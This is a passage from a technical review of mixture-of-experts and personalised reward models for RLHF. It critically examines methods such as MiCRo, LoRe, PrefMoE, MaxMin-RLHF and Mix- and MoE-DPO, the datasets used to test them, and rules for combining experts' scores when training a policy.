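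Clarity, rigour and accuracy account for 15.1 points of the 16.2-point gain. MiCRo raised the score on clarity from 47% to 92%. The router did worse than the single head on creativity (63% against 68%) and storytelling (75% against 84%). One of the ten heads gets 90% of the creativity pairs right, so the router often failed to select it.

The single head in the third row is a fairer baseline. It was trained on ordinary preference pairs and has no router, yet it scores 80.04% on the same test, only two points less than the full method trained on RPR. MiCRo's gain in that row is 1.0 point, which is less than the test's sampling error (about 1.5 points for 699 pairs). The 3.8-point gain in the last row is more convincing.

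One of the comparisons also looks faulty, because the static mixture's scores on the nine attributes are identical to four decimal places in the first and last rows. The paper probably prints the scores of the model trained on HelpSteer2 in both rows. If so, it contains no result for a static mixture trained and tested on RPR.

On HelpSteer2, the router gained 4.5 to 6.3 points on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and lost about 3 on complexity and verbosity. The stated criterion was always one of five fixed sentences, such as a request for sophisticated language with elevated vocabulary. The router only had to recognise these sentences, which is much easier than understanding what a user asks for. RPR is harder because its criteria are specific to each prompt. One criterion is an accurate account of the HTTP requests behind a desktop login.

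*MiCRo* also reports results from using HyRe's rule to weight MiCRo's heads, with labelled pairs from the test attribute in place of a criterion. This reached 89.74% on RPR, 7.6 points more than the criterion router and close to the 92.1% that choosing the best head for each attribute would give. The paper says that HyRe had 16 labelled pairs per attribute, although the reported accuracies fit test sets with only eight pairs removed. Either way, a few labelled pairs selected the right heads more reliably than a written criterion did. However, every new user has to label some pairs first, which the criterion router doesn't require.

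The framework also allows demographics and past conversations as context, but the experiments used only explicit criteria. The researchers list this as a limitation because real users often don't state their intent.

### Few-shot adaptation of sparse experts

Wang and colleagues tested whether their sparse experts, trained with penalties that keep routing decisive and heads uncorrelated, are easier to recombine than ordinary ones. They trained the experts on preference-700K, without any RPR data, then froze them and adapted the router to seven RPR attributes with Hedge, using 50 examples. The table shows average accuracy before and after this adaptation. SARM builds its score from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation into many rarely active parts.

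| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | 46.3% | 72.1% | +25.8 |
| SARM | 48.8% | 64.1% | +15.3 |
| Conventional mixture | 43.9% | 53.5% | +9.6 |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | +9.4 |
| HyRe | 43.5% | 49.5% | +6.0 |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% | +0.6 |

Since the sparse and conventional mixtures have the same architecture, data and adaptation method, the difference between them should come from the experts. If all experts rank answers almost the same way, no choice of weights can change the ranking much. Adaptation barely changes ArmoRM, probably for a related reason, since its heads score qualities such as correctness and verbosity, which can't be combined into a preference for humour.

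Most of the models started below 50% because a general reward model scores sober answers higher, which is wrong when the criterion is humour or creativity. The sparse mixture rose from 30% to 81% on humour, but only from 75% to 83% on scientific rigour, where it was already good. On user-friendliness it reached 55%, still close to guessing. Five examples produced a gain of about 14 points, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 examples.

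The size of the sparse experts' lead depends on the training data. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, they scored 80.2% and the conventional mixture 65.9%. When all the models trained on LMArena, whose users seem to like creative answers more, HyRe scored highest at 80.0%, followed by the sparse experts at 79.2% and the conventional mixture at 78.7%. The sparse experts still gained the most, but partly because they started lower.

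These figures can't be compared directly with MiCRo's 82.18%, which averages nine attributes instead of seven and comes from heads trained on RPR itself. The 2026 experiment also appears to fit a separate router to each attribute, while MiCRo trains one router that takes the criterion as input.

The results differ even before any router is trained. A single head trained on preference-700K, with the same 3-billion-parameter backbone, gets 94% of the humour pairs right in *MiCRo* and 30% in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The reported accuracies fit the same number of test pairs, so both experiments probably used the same pairs. The difference most likely comes from the prompt. *MiCRo* includes the criterion in its test prompts, so the backbone receives it as input, and the later experiment may have left it out. If so, the heads' scores in *MiCRo* already reflect the criterion before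 any routing, which would also explain why its single head does so well across datasets.

The same researchers also adapted the models to five simulated users from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models scored every response. Each simulated user is a set of weights on those ten reward models, and each labelled pair consists of the responses that the user's weights rank highest and lowest. With 50 pairs per user, the sparse mixture gained 2.5 points, while the conventional mixture lost 0.7 and MiCRo lost 0.9.

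These changes are small because the users mostly agree about which response is best and which is worst, and a single head already gets 92.4% right. The adapted sparse mixture reached 94.1%, compared with 93.5% for the conventional mixture before adaptation, but with about 1,000 test pairs, that lead is within the sampling error. Sparse experts would therefore do little to improve accuracy for these users.

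### Learning a set of weights for each person

If the training labels carry annotator identifiers, the developer can learn the heads and each person's weights together. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give person i the reward

rᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ Rₖ(x, y)

where the heads Rₖ are common to everybody and the weights wᵢₖ are non-negative and sum to one. LoRe averages rewards, but the weights depend on the person, so two people can get opposite rankings of the same responses. Recommender systems predict film ratings in a similar way, from a few shared dimensions of taste.

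For a new user, the method keeps the heads fixed and fits only the weights. In the newsletter example, with one head for clarity and one for creativity, the plain answer wins if the weight on clarity is above 0.56, so a user who picks it probably has a weight above that. If the plainer answer in a second pair wins only above 0.8, and the same user picks the livelier one, the weight probably lies between 0.56 and 0.8. With B heads there are only B − 1 numbers to estimate, instead of the thousands in a backbone's representation, so a few choices can narrow the weights considerably.

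Two other methods also represent each person by a small amount of learned information:

- PAL gives each user a point in a learned space, computed as a weighted average of several shared prototypes, and scores a response by its position relative to that point. One version of PAL is a special case of LoRe's formula.
- VPL, or variational preference learning, has a second network that reads a user's labelled pairs and turns them into a code. The reward model takes the code as an additional input. A new user needs no fitting, because the network produces the code directly.

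Bose and colleagues tested all three on people the models had not seen in training, using three datasets. The first contains users simulated from PersonalLLM's ten reward models. The second contains summaries of Reddit posts, labelled by 40 paid workers. The third, PRISM, contains conversations with participants from 75 countries and is unrelated to the reward model of the same name.

| Dataset | Choices per new user | Single head | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
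|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Summaries, 100 labels per training worker | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Summaries, 150 labels per training worker | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM conversations | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe comes first in every comparison, although its developers also ran the competing methods. The simulated users in the first row are an easy case because almost every one follows only one of the ten reward models, so the thousand users form about ten groups with clear-cut tastes. On the summaries, LoRe's lead over the single head fell from 6.2 to 2.4 points when each training worker supplied 50% more labels.

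The ten-point gain on the PRISM conversations is surprisingly large for about four choices per person. Some of it may come from weights that fit the topic rather than the person, since participants held their own conversations and a user's earlier choices and later test pairs could well concern similar subjects. PAL had the opposite problem, scoring 70.8% on people it had trained on and 59.0% on new ones.

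Accurate predictions for each person don't show that any head corresponds to a taste that somebody holds. Suppose one user weights two heads, which might represent criteria, at 0.7 and 0.3, and another user weights them at 0.3 and 0.7. A second model could have one head for each user, equal to that user's blend, and give exactly the same scores. No preference data from these two users could distinguish the models.

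A developer without identifiers can still use HyRe, or DRMs, which need no training of heads. DRMs apply principal component analysis to a language model's representations of responses to find the directions along which they vary most. Each direction serves as a head, and a few labelled examples set the weights. *MiCRo* notes that the results depend on the choice of language model. The directions of greatest variation also may not be the ones people disagree about.

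Most of these methods allow only non-negative weights, so they can only blend the existing heads. If one head prefers formal answers and the others ignore formality, no weighting will represent a user who dislikes formality. This can limit how well the methods adapt. When Lee and colleagues used HyRe to adapt an ensemble to the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, its accuracy on them rose from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the whole model on such labels gave 73.3%.

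### Harmful and misread preferences

A person's preferences are easy to misjudge from a few choices. Suppose a mixture has 20 heads unrelated to a user's tastes, each agreeing with any given choice half the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least one head matches the user's first five choices is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. HyRe's rule reduces this problem by leaving some weight on heads with one or two errors, but can't eliminate it. On RewardBench, adapting a 2-billion-parameter model with one labelled pair per subset lowered its accuracy from 87.1% to 86.5%, while using five per subset raised it to 88.5%.

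A head that fits the user's choices may also reward traits the user never asked for. In MiCRo's mixture for RPR, the head that does best on creativity picks the less accurate answer in 69% of the accuracy pairs, so using it for someone who asks for creative answers would also reward inaccuracy. Similarly, the model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels chose the more harmful response in about two thirds of the harmlessness pairs. Checking a head only on the attribute that led the router to select it would miss both effects.

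Some users will want harmful answers and choose them. *MiCRo* warns that heads learned without supervision may represent malicious preferences, which a router could then select. Wang and colleagues add that fitting a reward model closely to one person could bypass general rules about fairness and safety, or reinforce addictive use. Reweighting offers some protection, because the router can only produce preferences that some blend of the heads contains. But adding more varied heads to serve more people weakens that protection. It seems safer to score safety separately, with a weight that no user's choices can change.

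Lee and colleagues recommend filtering user-supplied examples and restricting the kinds of feedback that count. They also note that a developer can log the examples and the resulting weights, which makes adaptation easier to audit than a change spread across a whole network. The log is useful only if someone can interpret the heads. When Wang and colleagues adapted their sparse mixture to "innovativeness", the expert that gained the most weight had a description that mentions questions with a factual error, a logical fallacy or an absurd premise. They consider such matches plausible, but the description covers only the prompts the expert handles, so an auditor couldn't tell which answers the user will get.

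## Testing on people who disagree about the same answers

A router that follows a stated criterion may still fail when two people who share that criterion want different answers. The tests of router-based models described so far can't detect this failure, because none of them scores a model on real people who chose differently between the same two answers. RPR reverses the criterion, and HelpSteer2 supplies ratings of different attributes. Wang and colleagues tested their sparse experts on PersonalLLM, whose users are weighted blends of ten reward models.

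### What the test needs

Testing how a model handles conflicting preferences between people requires labels from several people on each pair of answers, because a single label can't show whether anyone disagreed. Each label also needs an annotator identifier so that the tester can compare a prediction with a particular person's choice and the router can use that person's other labels.

The tester has to hold out pairs, because a model tested on its training pairs could repeat choices it had memorised. Holding out people as well shows whether the model can infer a new person's preferences from a few choices or only works for people in the training data. The hardest and most useful score is for new people on new pairs. Each new person still has to label a few other pairs so that the router can set weights for them. These pairs should cover different topics from the test pairs, since otherwise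 weights that fit the topic could be mistaken for weights that fit the person.

The test should include some pairs on which people agree. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model that predicts differences between groups on such questions is amplifying stereotypes. Another useful check is to give the router someone else's past choices. If its accuracy stays the same, the improvement over a single score didn't come from information about the person.

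### Ten annotators and one pair

Suppose six of ten annotators prefer answer A, four prefer answer B, and all of them would make the same choice again. The table compares single scores with mixtures of two heads. One head scores A 3 points higher than B, and the other scores B 3 points higher than A. The mixtures average the heads' probabilities. The router with annotator information puts all the weight on one head for each person.

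| Model | Majority choice | Individual choices right | Predicted share for A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, margin 0.41 | Right | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.67 |
| Single score, margin 3 | Right | 6 of 10 | 95% | 1.25 |
| Prompt-only router, weights 0.61 and 0.39 | Right | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.67 |
| Router with annotator information, everyone placed correctly | Right | 10 of 10 | 59% | 0.05 |
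| The same router, one person from each camp misplaced | Right | 8 of 10 | 59% | 0.65 |

Majority accuracy doesn't separate the five models on this pair, because all of them predict the majority choice. The predicted split shows that the single score is overconfident, but it doesn't distinguish the prompt-only router from the router that has each annotator's preferences. Only accuracy on individual choices distinguishes those two, because a model without information about the annotator can get at most 60% of the choices right.

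In the last row, the errors for the two misplaced people cancel out, so the predicted split doesn't change. The loss is almost as high as for the calibrated single score, because the model gives a high probability to the wrong preference for both of them. If the tester shuffled the annotators' histories at random, a router that had placed everyone correctly would drop to an expected accuracy of 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, which is worse than ignoring the annotator.

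Ten labels also leave the true split uncertain. If 60% of a large population prefers A, ten randomly chosen people will divide evenly 20% of the time, and a majority will favour B 17% of the time. Majority labels on divided pairs are therefore unreliable, and a tester needs many pairs to judge whether the predicted shares are right.

Wu and Bodhwani describe one measure for cases with more than two answers, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. In their example, a group chooses three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, even though the model gives a share of zero to an answer that one person in ten chose. A tester should check for such answers separately.

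### Robot control with a hundred annotators

*PrefMoE* comes closer to a test on people, because crowds of annotators labelled its training data. They watched pairs of recordings of a simulated robot and chose the one they preferred or declared a tie. One hundred annotators labelled the locomotion and maze tasks, and their labels were published with Yuan, Hao and colleagues' *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting such feedback. Ten annotators labelled the manipulation tasks.

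Encoders shared by all experts first process the robot's states and actions separately. Four expert encoders then relate the states to the actions, and each produces a reward for every step. The designers put the experts at this stage because they expect people to agree about obvious progress, such as finishing a task, but to differ over qualities like smoothness and efficiency. A small router uses the shared encoders' average output over the segment to set the weights for averaging the experts' rewards.

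A balance penalty discourages the router from relying on one expert. If ḡₖ is expert k's average weight over a batch, the penalty is

0.01 × Σₖ (ḡₖ − 1/4)²

Complete collapse would add only 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 to the loss. Even so, the researchers report that without the penalty, a single expert came to dominate within the first 1,000 of 10,000 passes through the data.

They then used each reward model to train a policy and measured the policy's performance. One baseline scores each step separately, and another, RIME-offline, does the same but filters out labels it flags as probably wrong. The most informative baseline is PrefMMT, an earlier model that is identical to PrefMoE with one expert. Locomotion and maze scores use a scale on which 100 is roughly expert performance, and manipulation scores are success rates.

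| Domain | Step by step | RIME-offline | One expert | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (six tasks) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Maze navigation (two tasks) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Manipulation (five tasks) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The six locomotion scores listed for the four-expert model actually average 83.5, so its lead over one expert is 6.1 points rather than 6.9. Judging by the variation across five random seeds, that lead has a standard error of about 1.0. The maze lead of 6.4 points has a standard error of about 1.3, so both leads are probably real. The manipulation lead of 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.8, could easily be due to chance. One expert did better than four at opening a door (80.8% against 74.7%), and the step-by-step model did best at closing a window.

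The researchers attribute the weak manipulation results to tasks on which annotators largely agree, but they give no rates of disagreement. They use the same argument to explain their claim that one expert beats four in the medium-sized maze, but their table shows four experts winning there by 65.1 to 60.4.

### Separated preferences or resistance to noise

If the experts separate people's preferences, their advantage should grow with the number of people. The researchers trained the reward models on labels from 10, 25, 50 and 100 annotators, keeping the number of pairs the same. As the number of annotators grew, the four-expert model's locomotion score hardly changed, while the one-expert model's score fell sharply. The two scores were about equal with 10 annotators, and the table shows the gap with 100. This fits the idea that the experts learn different preferences. But a larger pool may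 also contain more careless or inconsistent labels, and four experts may handle that noise better than one.

The experiment with flipped labels supports the second explanation. The researchers reversed an extra 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. With each additional 10%, the one-expert model lost about 6.8 points and the four-expert model about 3.4. RIME-offline lost only 2.5, though it started lower. By 30%, the four-expert model's lead over one expert had grown from about 7 points to about 17. Random flips contain no preferences to separate, yet they increased the lead more than raising the number of annotators from 10 to 100 did.

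*PrefMoE* suggests that the router can protect the specialised experts by sending corrupted pairs to a general-purpose one. It is hard to see how, since the router's only input is the recorded segment. Flipping a label doesn't change the segment, so the router can't distinguish corrupted pairs from clean ones.

It also can't distinguish between annotators, so two people who compare the same segments get the same prediction. The router computes its weights separately for each segment, so different blends of experts may score the two sides of one comparison.

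The extra experts also add capacity, because each one is a full encoder with its own parameters. Comparing against a single encoder with as many parameters as all four would help separate these effects. So would comparing against four encoders with fixed, equal weights, which would show how much of the gain comes from averaging several models rather than routing among them. *PrefMoE* includes neither control. It also reports no accuracy on held-out labels, and its validation data hold out pairs rather than people.

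The paper's most direct claim of specialisation is that, on a hopping task, one expert appears to reward a stable gait and another forward progress. A builder who knows which annotator gave each label could test such claims by finding the expert that best predicts half of a person's labels and checking whether it also best predicts the other half. Without such a result, the gains more likely come from capacity and resistance to noise than from specialisation.

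### Datasets that keep annotators apart

For language models, two public datasets record who made each choice. One is PRISM, a collection of conversations that Bose and colleagues used to test LoRe. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the other, Community Alignment, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Their comparison also includes HH-RLHF.

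| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separate data for each annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so no two of them judged the same answers. Researchers can use the dataset to test whether a model predicts a person's choices, but not whether it separates people who disagree about a given pair of answers. Community Alignment supports both tests. Its annotators choose the best of four responses, so two people who pick different responses disagree about which of those two is better. Someone who picks a third response gives no information about that pair, so it is simpler to have a model predict the choice among all four and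 compare the share each response receives.

In Community Alignment, annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words. These explanations could help a researcher find out why people disagree, for example whether they have different tastes or someone misread the prompt.

Even when annotators are identified, a conflict between them stays hidden if the answers don't differ on the point they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but a dataset with only secular replies can't record this difference.

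The Community Alignment study surveyed 15,000 people, who chose among responses written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of the human preferences. When a model generated four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single prompt raised this to 60%. The Community Alignment dataset uses such requests, so it is a better source of real conflicts than independently generated responses would be.

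How much the candidate responses vary also affects what models can learn. Zhang and colleagues relabelled PRISM's prompts with a GPT-4o judge that favoured one chosen value at a time, then fine-tuned models on the labels. With PRISM's original responses, the tuned models beat the untuned ones on that value about as often as expected by chance. With the deliberately varied responses, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, the experiment shows the effect of the candidate responses, not how well the models would please people.

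### Shortcuts that look like personal taste

A model can predict choices in these datasets for reasons unrelated to conflicting values. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a single-score reward model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset, splitting the data by person. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare how well the model predicted a choice when it had trained on that pair and when it hadn't.

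On PRISM, the identity of the chatbot that wrote each response best explained these results. In the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, the participant compares about four answers from a pool of 21 chatbots. The reward model learned to favour the style of the chatbots that people usually liked, and it did noticeably worse when both answers came from the same chatbot, especially on pairs from its training data.

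A router that sees a person's past choices could use the same shortcut by learning which chatbot's style that person likes. This might explain part of LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM. Scoring only pairs from the same chatbot would be a stricter test, and both PRISM's later turns and Community Alignment include such pairs.

When a reward model is tested on people held out of training, a change in recruitment could look like a difference in taste. On Community Alignment, predictions were much worse for unseen annotators with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this, but almost all of these annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment. A tester should therefore check that the training and test groups each include people from both waves.

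Demographic information may be a poor substitute for data on people's choices. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a separate rating scale for each PRISM participant and tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the differences. The only effect that survived correction for multiple tests was that of gender on baseline ratings, where it explained 1.8% of the variation. These results concern how people use a scale from 0 to 100, so they don't rule out larger demographic differences in which answers people prefer.

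### One head per annotator

The most direct way to model annotators separately is to give each one a head. The router is then a lookup table that uses the annotator's identifier to select the head. This model can represent any disagreement between people who have labelled before, and averaging its predictions over those people gives the expected split.

Fitting a separate linear head for each annotator is difficult because there is so little data. LoRe's backbone represents each response with 4,096 numbers, so heads for Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators would need almost 15 million coefficients in total. The median annotator supplies 67 comparisons to fit 4,096 coefficients, and a new user would have no head.

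A standard remedy is to pull each person's estimate towards the population average, and more strongly when that person has supplied little data. Raj does this for the rating scales. The weight on a person's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. If τ² is 1 and V is 4, the person's own estimate gets 20% of the weight. With four times as many labels, V falls to about 1 and that weight rises to 50%.

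Raj's model predicts a person's rating as a slope times the reward score plus an offset. With one slope and offset for everybody, the typical error was 25.5 points on the 100-point scale. Fitting them separately for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and pulling those estimates towards the average reduced it to 23.3. So even with only two numbers to estimate per person, using other people's data helped.

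None of this changed how often the model picked the answer a person preferred, because multiplying scores by a positive slope and adding an offset doesn't change their order. Two people with opposite preferences still get the same ranking, so a model can predict individual ratings better without resolving any conflict about which answer is best. The underlying single-score model got 64.0% of choices right for 278 people who were not in its training data, which is a useful baseline for testing a router on PRISM.

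LoRe falls between giving everyone one score and giving each person a separate head, since people share the heads and differ only in their weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) takes a similar approach. It learns shared reward features, then fits a new person's weights by logistic regression on a few dozen pairs that the person has ranked. Its theoretical analysis bounds the model's error in terms of the number of examples and the number of raters. This matters when deciding whether to spend a labeling budget on more labels from the same people or on labels from more people.

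### Testing a router on Community Alignment

A search found no router-based reward model tested on PRISM or Community Alignment. LoRe is the closest, but it fits a fixed set of weights to each person rather than using a network to compute weights from an input. Its PRISM results also come from people who judged different answers. So there is no direct evidence yet that a learned router can separate people who disagree about the same answers.

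Community Alignment contains what such a test requires:

1. Hold out a fifth of the 2,582 shared prompts and a fifth of the annotators.
2. Train the heads and the router on the remaining data, along with a single score and a prompt-only router for comparison.
3. Give the router each held-out person's choices on other prompts. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations, so there should usually be enough.
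4. Measure individual accuracy and predicted shares on the held-out prompts.
5. Repeat the measurement after exchanging people's histories.

With at least ten labels per prompt, the held-out fifth contains more than 5,000 labels, of which roughly 1,000 come from held-out people. Accuracy on 1,000 labels has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the tester would need to repeat the experiment with several random splits to detect a small gain.

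A control dataset with less disagreement would also help, because a router that really separates people should gain less there. *MixDPO* (2026), which adds a model of preference strength to DPO, treats PRISM and Community Alignment as diverse datasets and HH-RLHF as a more uniform control. But HH-RLHF would be a poor control for a router, which can improve its results there just by recognising the type of prompt.

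## Using several experts to train a policy

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response the policy generates. A reward model can keep two groups' preferences separate until that number is computed, but the developer has to decide what the policy should do when the groups disagree.

### Three responses and two experts

Suppose two experts have equal weight and score three responses to one prompt. Response A gets 10 from the first expert and 0 from the second, B gets 0 and 10, and C gets 4 from both.

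| Rule | A | B | C | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B equally |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |
| Smooth maximum, log Σₖ gₖ exp(rₖ) | 9.3 | 9.3 | 4 | A and B equally |

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* combines the experts' rewards with a smooth maximum, under which a response that one group loves and the other hates scores very high. A developer can also pick one expert at random for each conversation and use only its scores, which gives A half the time and B half the time.

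If the developer knows which expert fits the user, no compromise is needed, and the user should get A or B. The choice of rule matters when the developer doesn't know which expert fits or when one answer has to serve everyone.

Policy training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

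With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the average gives A and B 42% each and C 16%, while the lower-score rule gives C 96%. With β = 0.1, C's probability under the average falls almost to zero, although its average score is only one point below A's. Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability, so a seemingly minor choice about how to combine scores can have large effects.

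### Scores without a common scale

As with PRISM's experts, adding a constant to all of one expert's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well that expert fits the labels. Suppose the second expert's scores were all 6 points higher.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scores | 10 and 6 | 0 and 16 | 4 and 10 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Lower score | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Smooth maximum | 9.3 | 15.3 | 9.3 |

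The averages all rise by 3, so a policy trained on the average doesn't change. But the lower-score rule now favours A instead of C, and the smooth maximum favours B instead of treating A and B equally. Preference labels can't show which set of scores is right.

These constants don't affect an average as long as the router's weights are the same for every response to the prompt. Adding c to expert k's scores then adds gₖ(x)c to the reward of every response, which cancels when two responses are compared.

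For the other rules, the developer has to choose a zero point. They can subtract each expert's score for a reference response, which removes the arbitrary constant but makes the winner depend on the reference. If C is the reference, the scores of A, B and C become (6, −4), (−4, 6) and (0, 0), and the lower-score rule favours C. If A is the reference, they become (0, 0), (−10, 10) and (−6, 4), and the rule favours A. Subtracting each expert's average score over responses from the starting model seems more neutral, because it doesn't single out one response.

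The size of the margins causes a different problem. A margin measures how consistently a group chooses, so a more decisive group has more influence on an average. Suppose a quarter of people choose A over B 99% of the time, which gives their expert a margin of 4.6. The other three quarters choose B 75% of the time, which gives theirs a margin of 1.1 in the other direction. Weighting the experts by group size gives

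0.25 × 4.6 − 0.75 × 1.1 ≈ 0.33 in favour of A

although about 56% of all labels would favour B. With a β of 0.1, training would multiply the policy's odds of A against B by about 26.

The smaller group may choose consistently because the answer matters a lot to its members, or because the difference is easy to see, as when one answer is too long. If the group never chose B, its best-fitting margin would be infinite, so the learned margin would depend on when training stopped and on any penalty for large scores.

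A developer can give experts equal influence by standardising their scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, already does something similar with a single reward. It generates several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and usually divides by the standard deviation. Doing this separately for each expert before combining the scores would remove constant offsets and differences in spread between experts. But if one expert scored all the responses almost equally, standardising would enlarge those tiny differences until they counted as much as another expert's large ones.

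### The worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues introduced the best-known method for protecting a minority, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. Its clustering step alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels and retraining each reward model on the labels of its annotators. It therefore needs to know which labels came from the same person. The policy then maximises the lowest group average,

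minₖ E[rₖ(x, y)], minus the penalty for leaving the starting model

Each update trains the policy on the reward model of the group whose average reward is currently lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that this improved results for minority groups without worsening them for the majority.

This objective can give a different result from the lower-score rule because it takes the minimum after averaging over the policy's responses. A policy that always answers with C gives both groups an average of 4. A policy that chooses A and B equally often gives both groups an average of 5. The objective therefore ranks the random policy higher, even though every answer it gives scores 0 with one of the groups. A developer who wants to avoid answers that one group finds terrible has to take the minimum for each response separately.

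The objective also averages over prompts, so a policy could favour one group on medical questions and the other on recipes. Because the objective compares scores between experts, it also depends on the arbitrary constants in those scores. If the second expert's scores are all 6 points higher, the best policy without a penalty chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, giving both groups an average score of 8.

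The worst-off rule is also dangerous because any expert can be the worst-off one, however few people it represents. One head in *MiCRo* almost always scored less accurate answers higher, and giving a head like that a veto would make the policy worse for nearly everyone. The rule makes sense for experts that a developer has checked against identified people, but it is risky for heads learned without supervision.

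### Matching the split of opinion

A developer can also keep a set of reward functions, chosen to match the split in annotators' preferences. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% of the functions should score A higher. The developer can train a separate policy on each function, and the system can pick a policy at random for each conversation.

This preserves some disagreements that a single score removes. When 60% of annotators rank three answers a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, a Bradley-Terry model scores b highest. Using two reward functions, one for each ranking, 60% and 40% of the time would give a in 60% of conversations and b in the rest. Three functions can also reproduce the cycle of majority preferences that no single score can represent.

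The target requires only the share of votes on each pair, so anonymous labels are enough if several people label the pair. But if everyone would choose A 60% of the time, two out of five functions will still favour B, and the policies trained on them may produce B almost every time. The set then represents a mild preference that everyone shares as a conflict between two groups.

Anonymous shares also don't link a group's preferences on one prompt to its preferences on another. A function could therefore favour short answers on one prompt and long answers on another, even if no annotator has that combination of tastes.

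### A policy for every expert

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* trains the expert policies directly from preference pairs, without first building a separate reward model. If wₖ(x) is the weight of expert k, the combined policy is

π(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) πₖ(y | x)

Sampling from this formula means choosing an expert and then generating the whole response with its policy.

One might expect each expert policy to pursue its own reward, so that one produces A and the other B. The stated objective doesn't require this. It maximises the smooth-maximum reward r, averaged over the combined policy, with a separate penalty for each expert. Since the combined policy is a weighted sum, the objective splits into

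Σₖ wₖ(x) × (average of r under πₖ − β × distance of πₖ from its starting model)

Every expert is therefore optimising the same r. This is hard to see in the derivation in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, which gives each expert a corrected reward, rₖ − log(qₖ/wₖ), where qₖ = wₖ exp(rₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(rⱼ). Substituting qₖ reduces the corrected reward to log Σⱼ wⱼ exp(rⱼ), which is r for every k. If the experts share a starting model, the exact solution makes them identical, and each would produce A and B equally often. Any specialisation has to come from the preference loss, which weights the experts differently for each label, and from the approximate way training alternates between policies and rewards.

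The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The preferences came from automatic scoring functions for sentiment, informativeness and grammar. The table shows average scores on 10,000 test prompts. The shared-network version has three output heads, while the other version has three complete copies of GPT-2.

| Policy | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
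|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Shared network, head 0 | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Shared network, head 1 | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Shared network, head 2 | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |
| Shared network, heads combined | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Three complete models, combined | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

Head 1 clearly leans towards positive reviews, but the heads don't divide the three criteria neatly. Head 0 is slightly better than head 1 on informativeness and almost as good as head 2 on grammar. During training, the heads' average responsibilities for the labels they were meant to specialise in moved from one third to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. Most of each label's weight therefore still went to the other heads, although the paper calls this a clear separation.

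The combined policy's reported informativeness score of 0.326 is also odd, because it is lower than any individual head's. If each response came from a single head, the average would fall between 0.342 and 0.396, apart from sampling error. The low score suggests that the implementation blends the heads while generating text, which can produce a response that none of the experts would have written. The three complete models did much better on grammar, but they also have about three times as many parameters as the ordinary policy.

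A second experiment trained two heads on film and book reviews, with a router that took the prompt as input. Before policy training, the router distinguished the two kinds of prompt about 65% of the time. Compared with ordinary DPO, sentiment scores rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. Both tasks rewarded positive reviews, so the experiment tested how well the method separated topics. The earlier film-review experiment involved several criteria, but neither experiment included people who disagreed. The method also allows the router to use facts about the user, which would be closer to the problem of conflicting preferences.

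### Settling the conflict for each user

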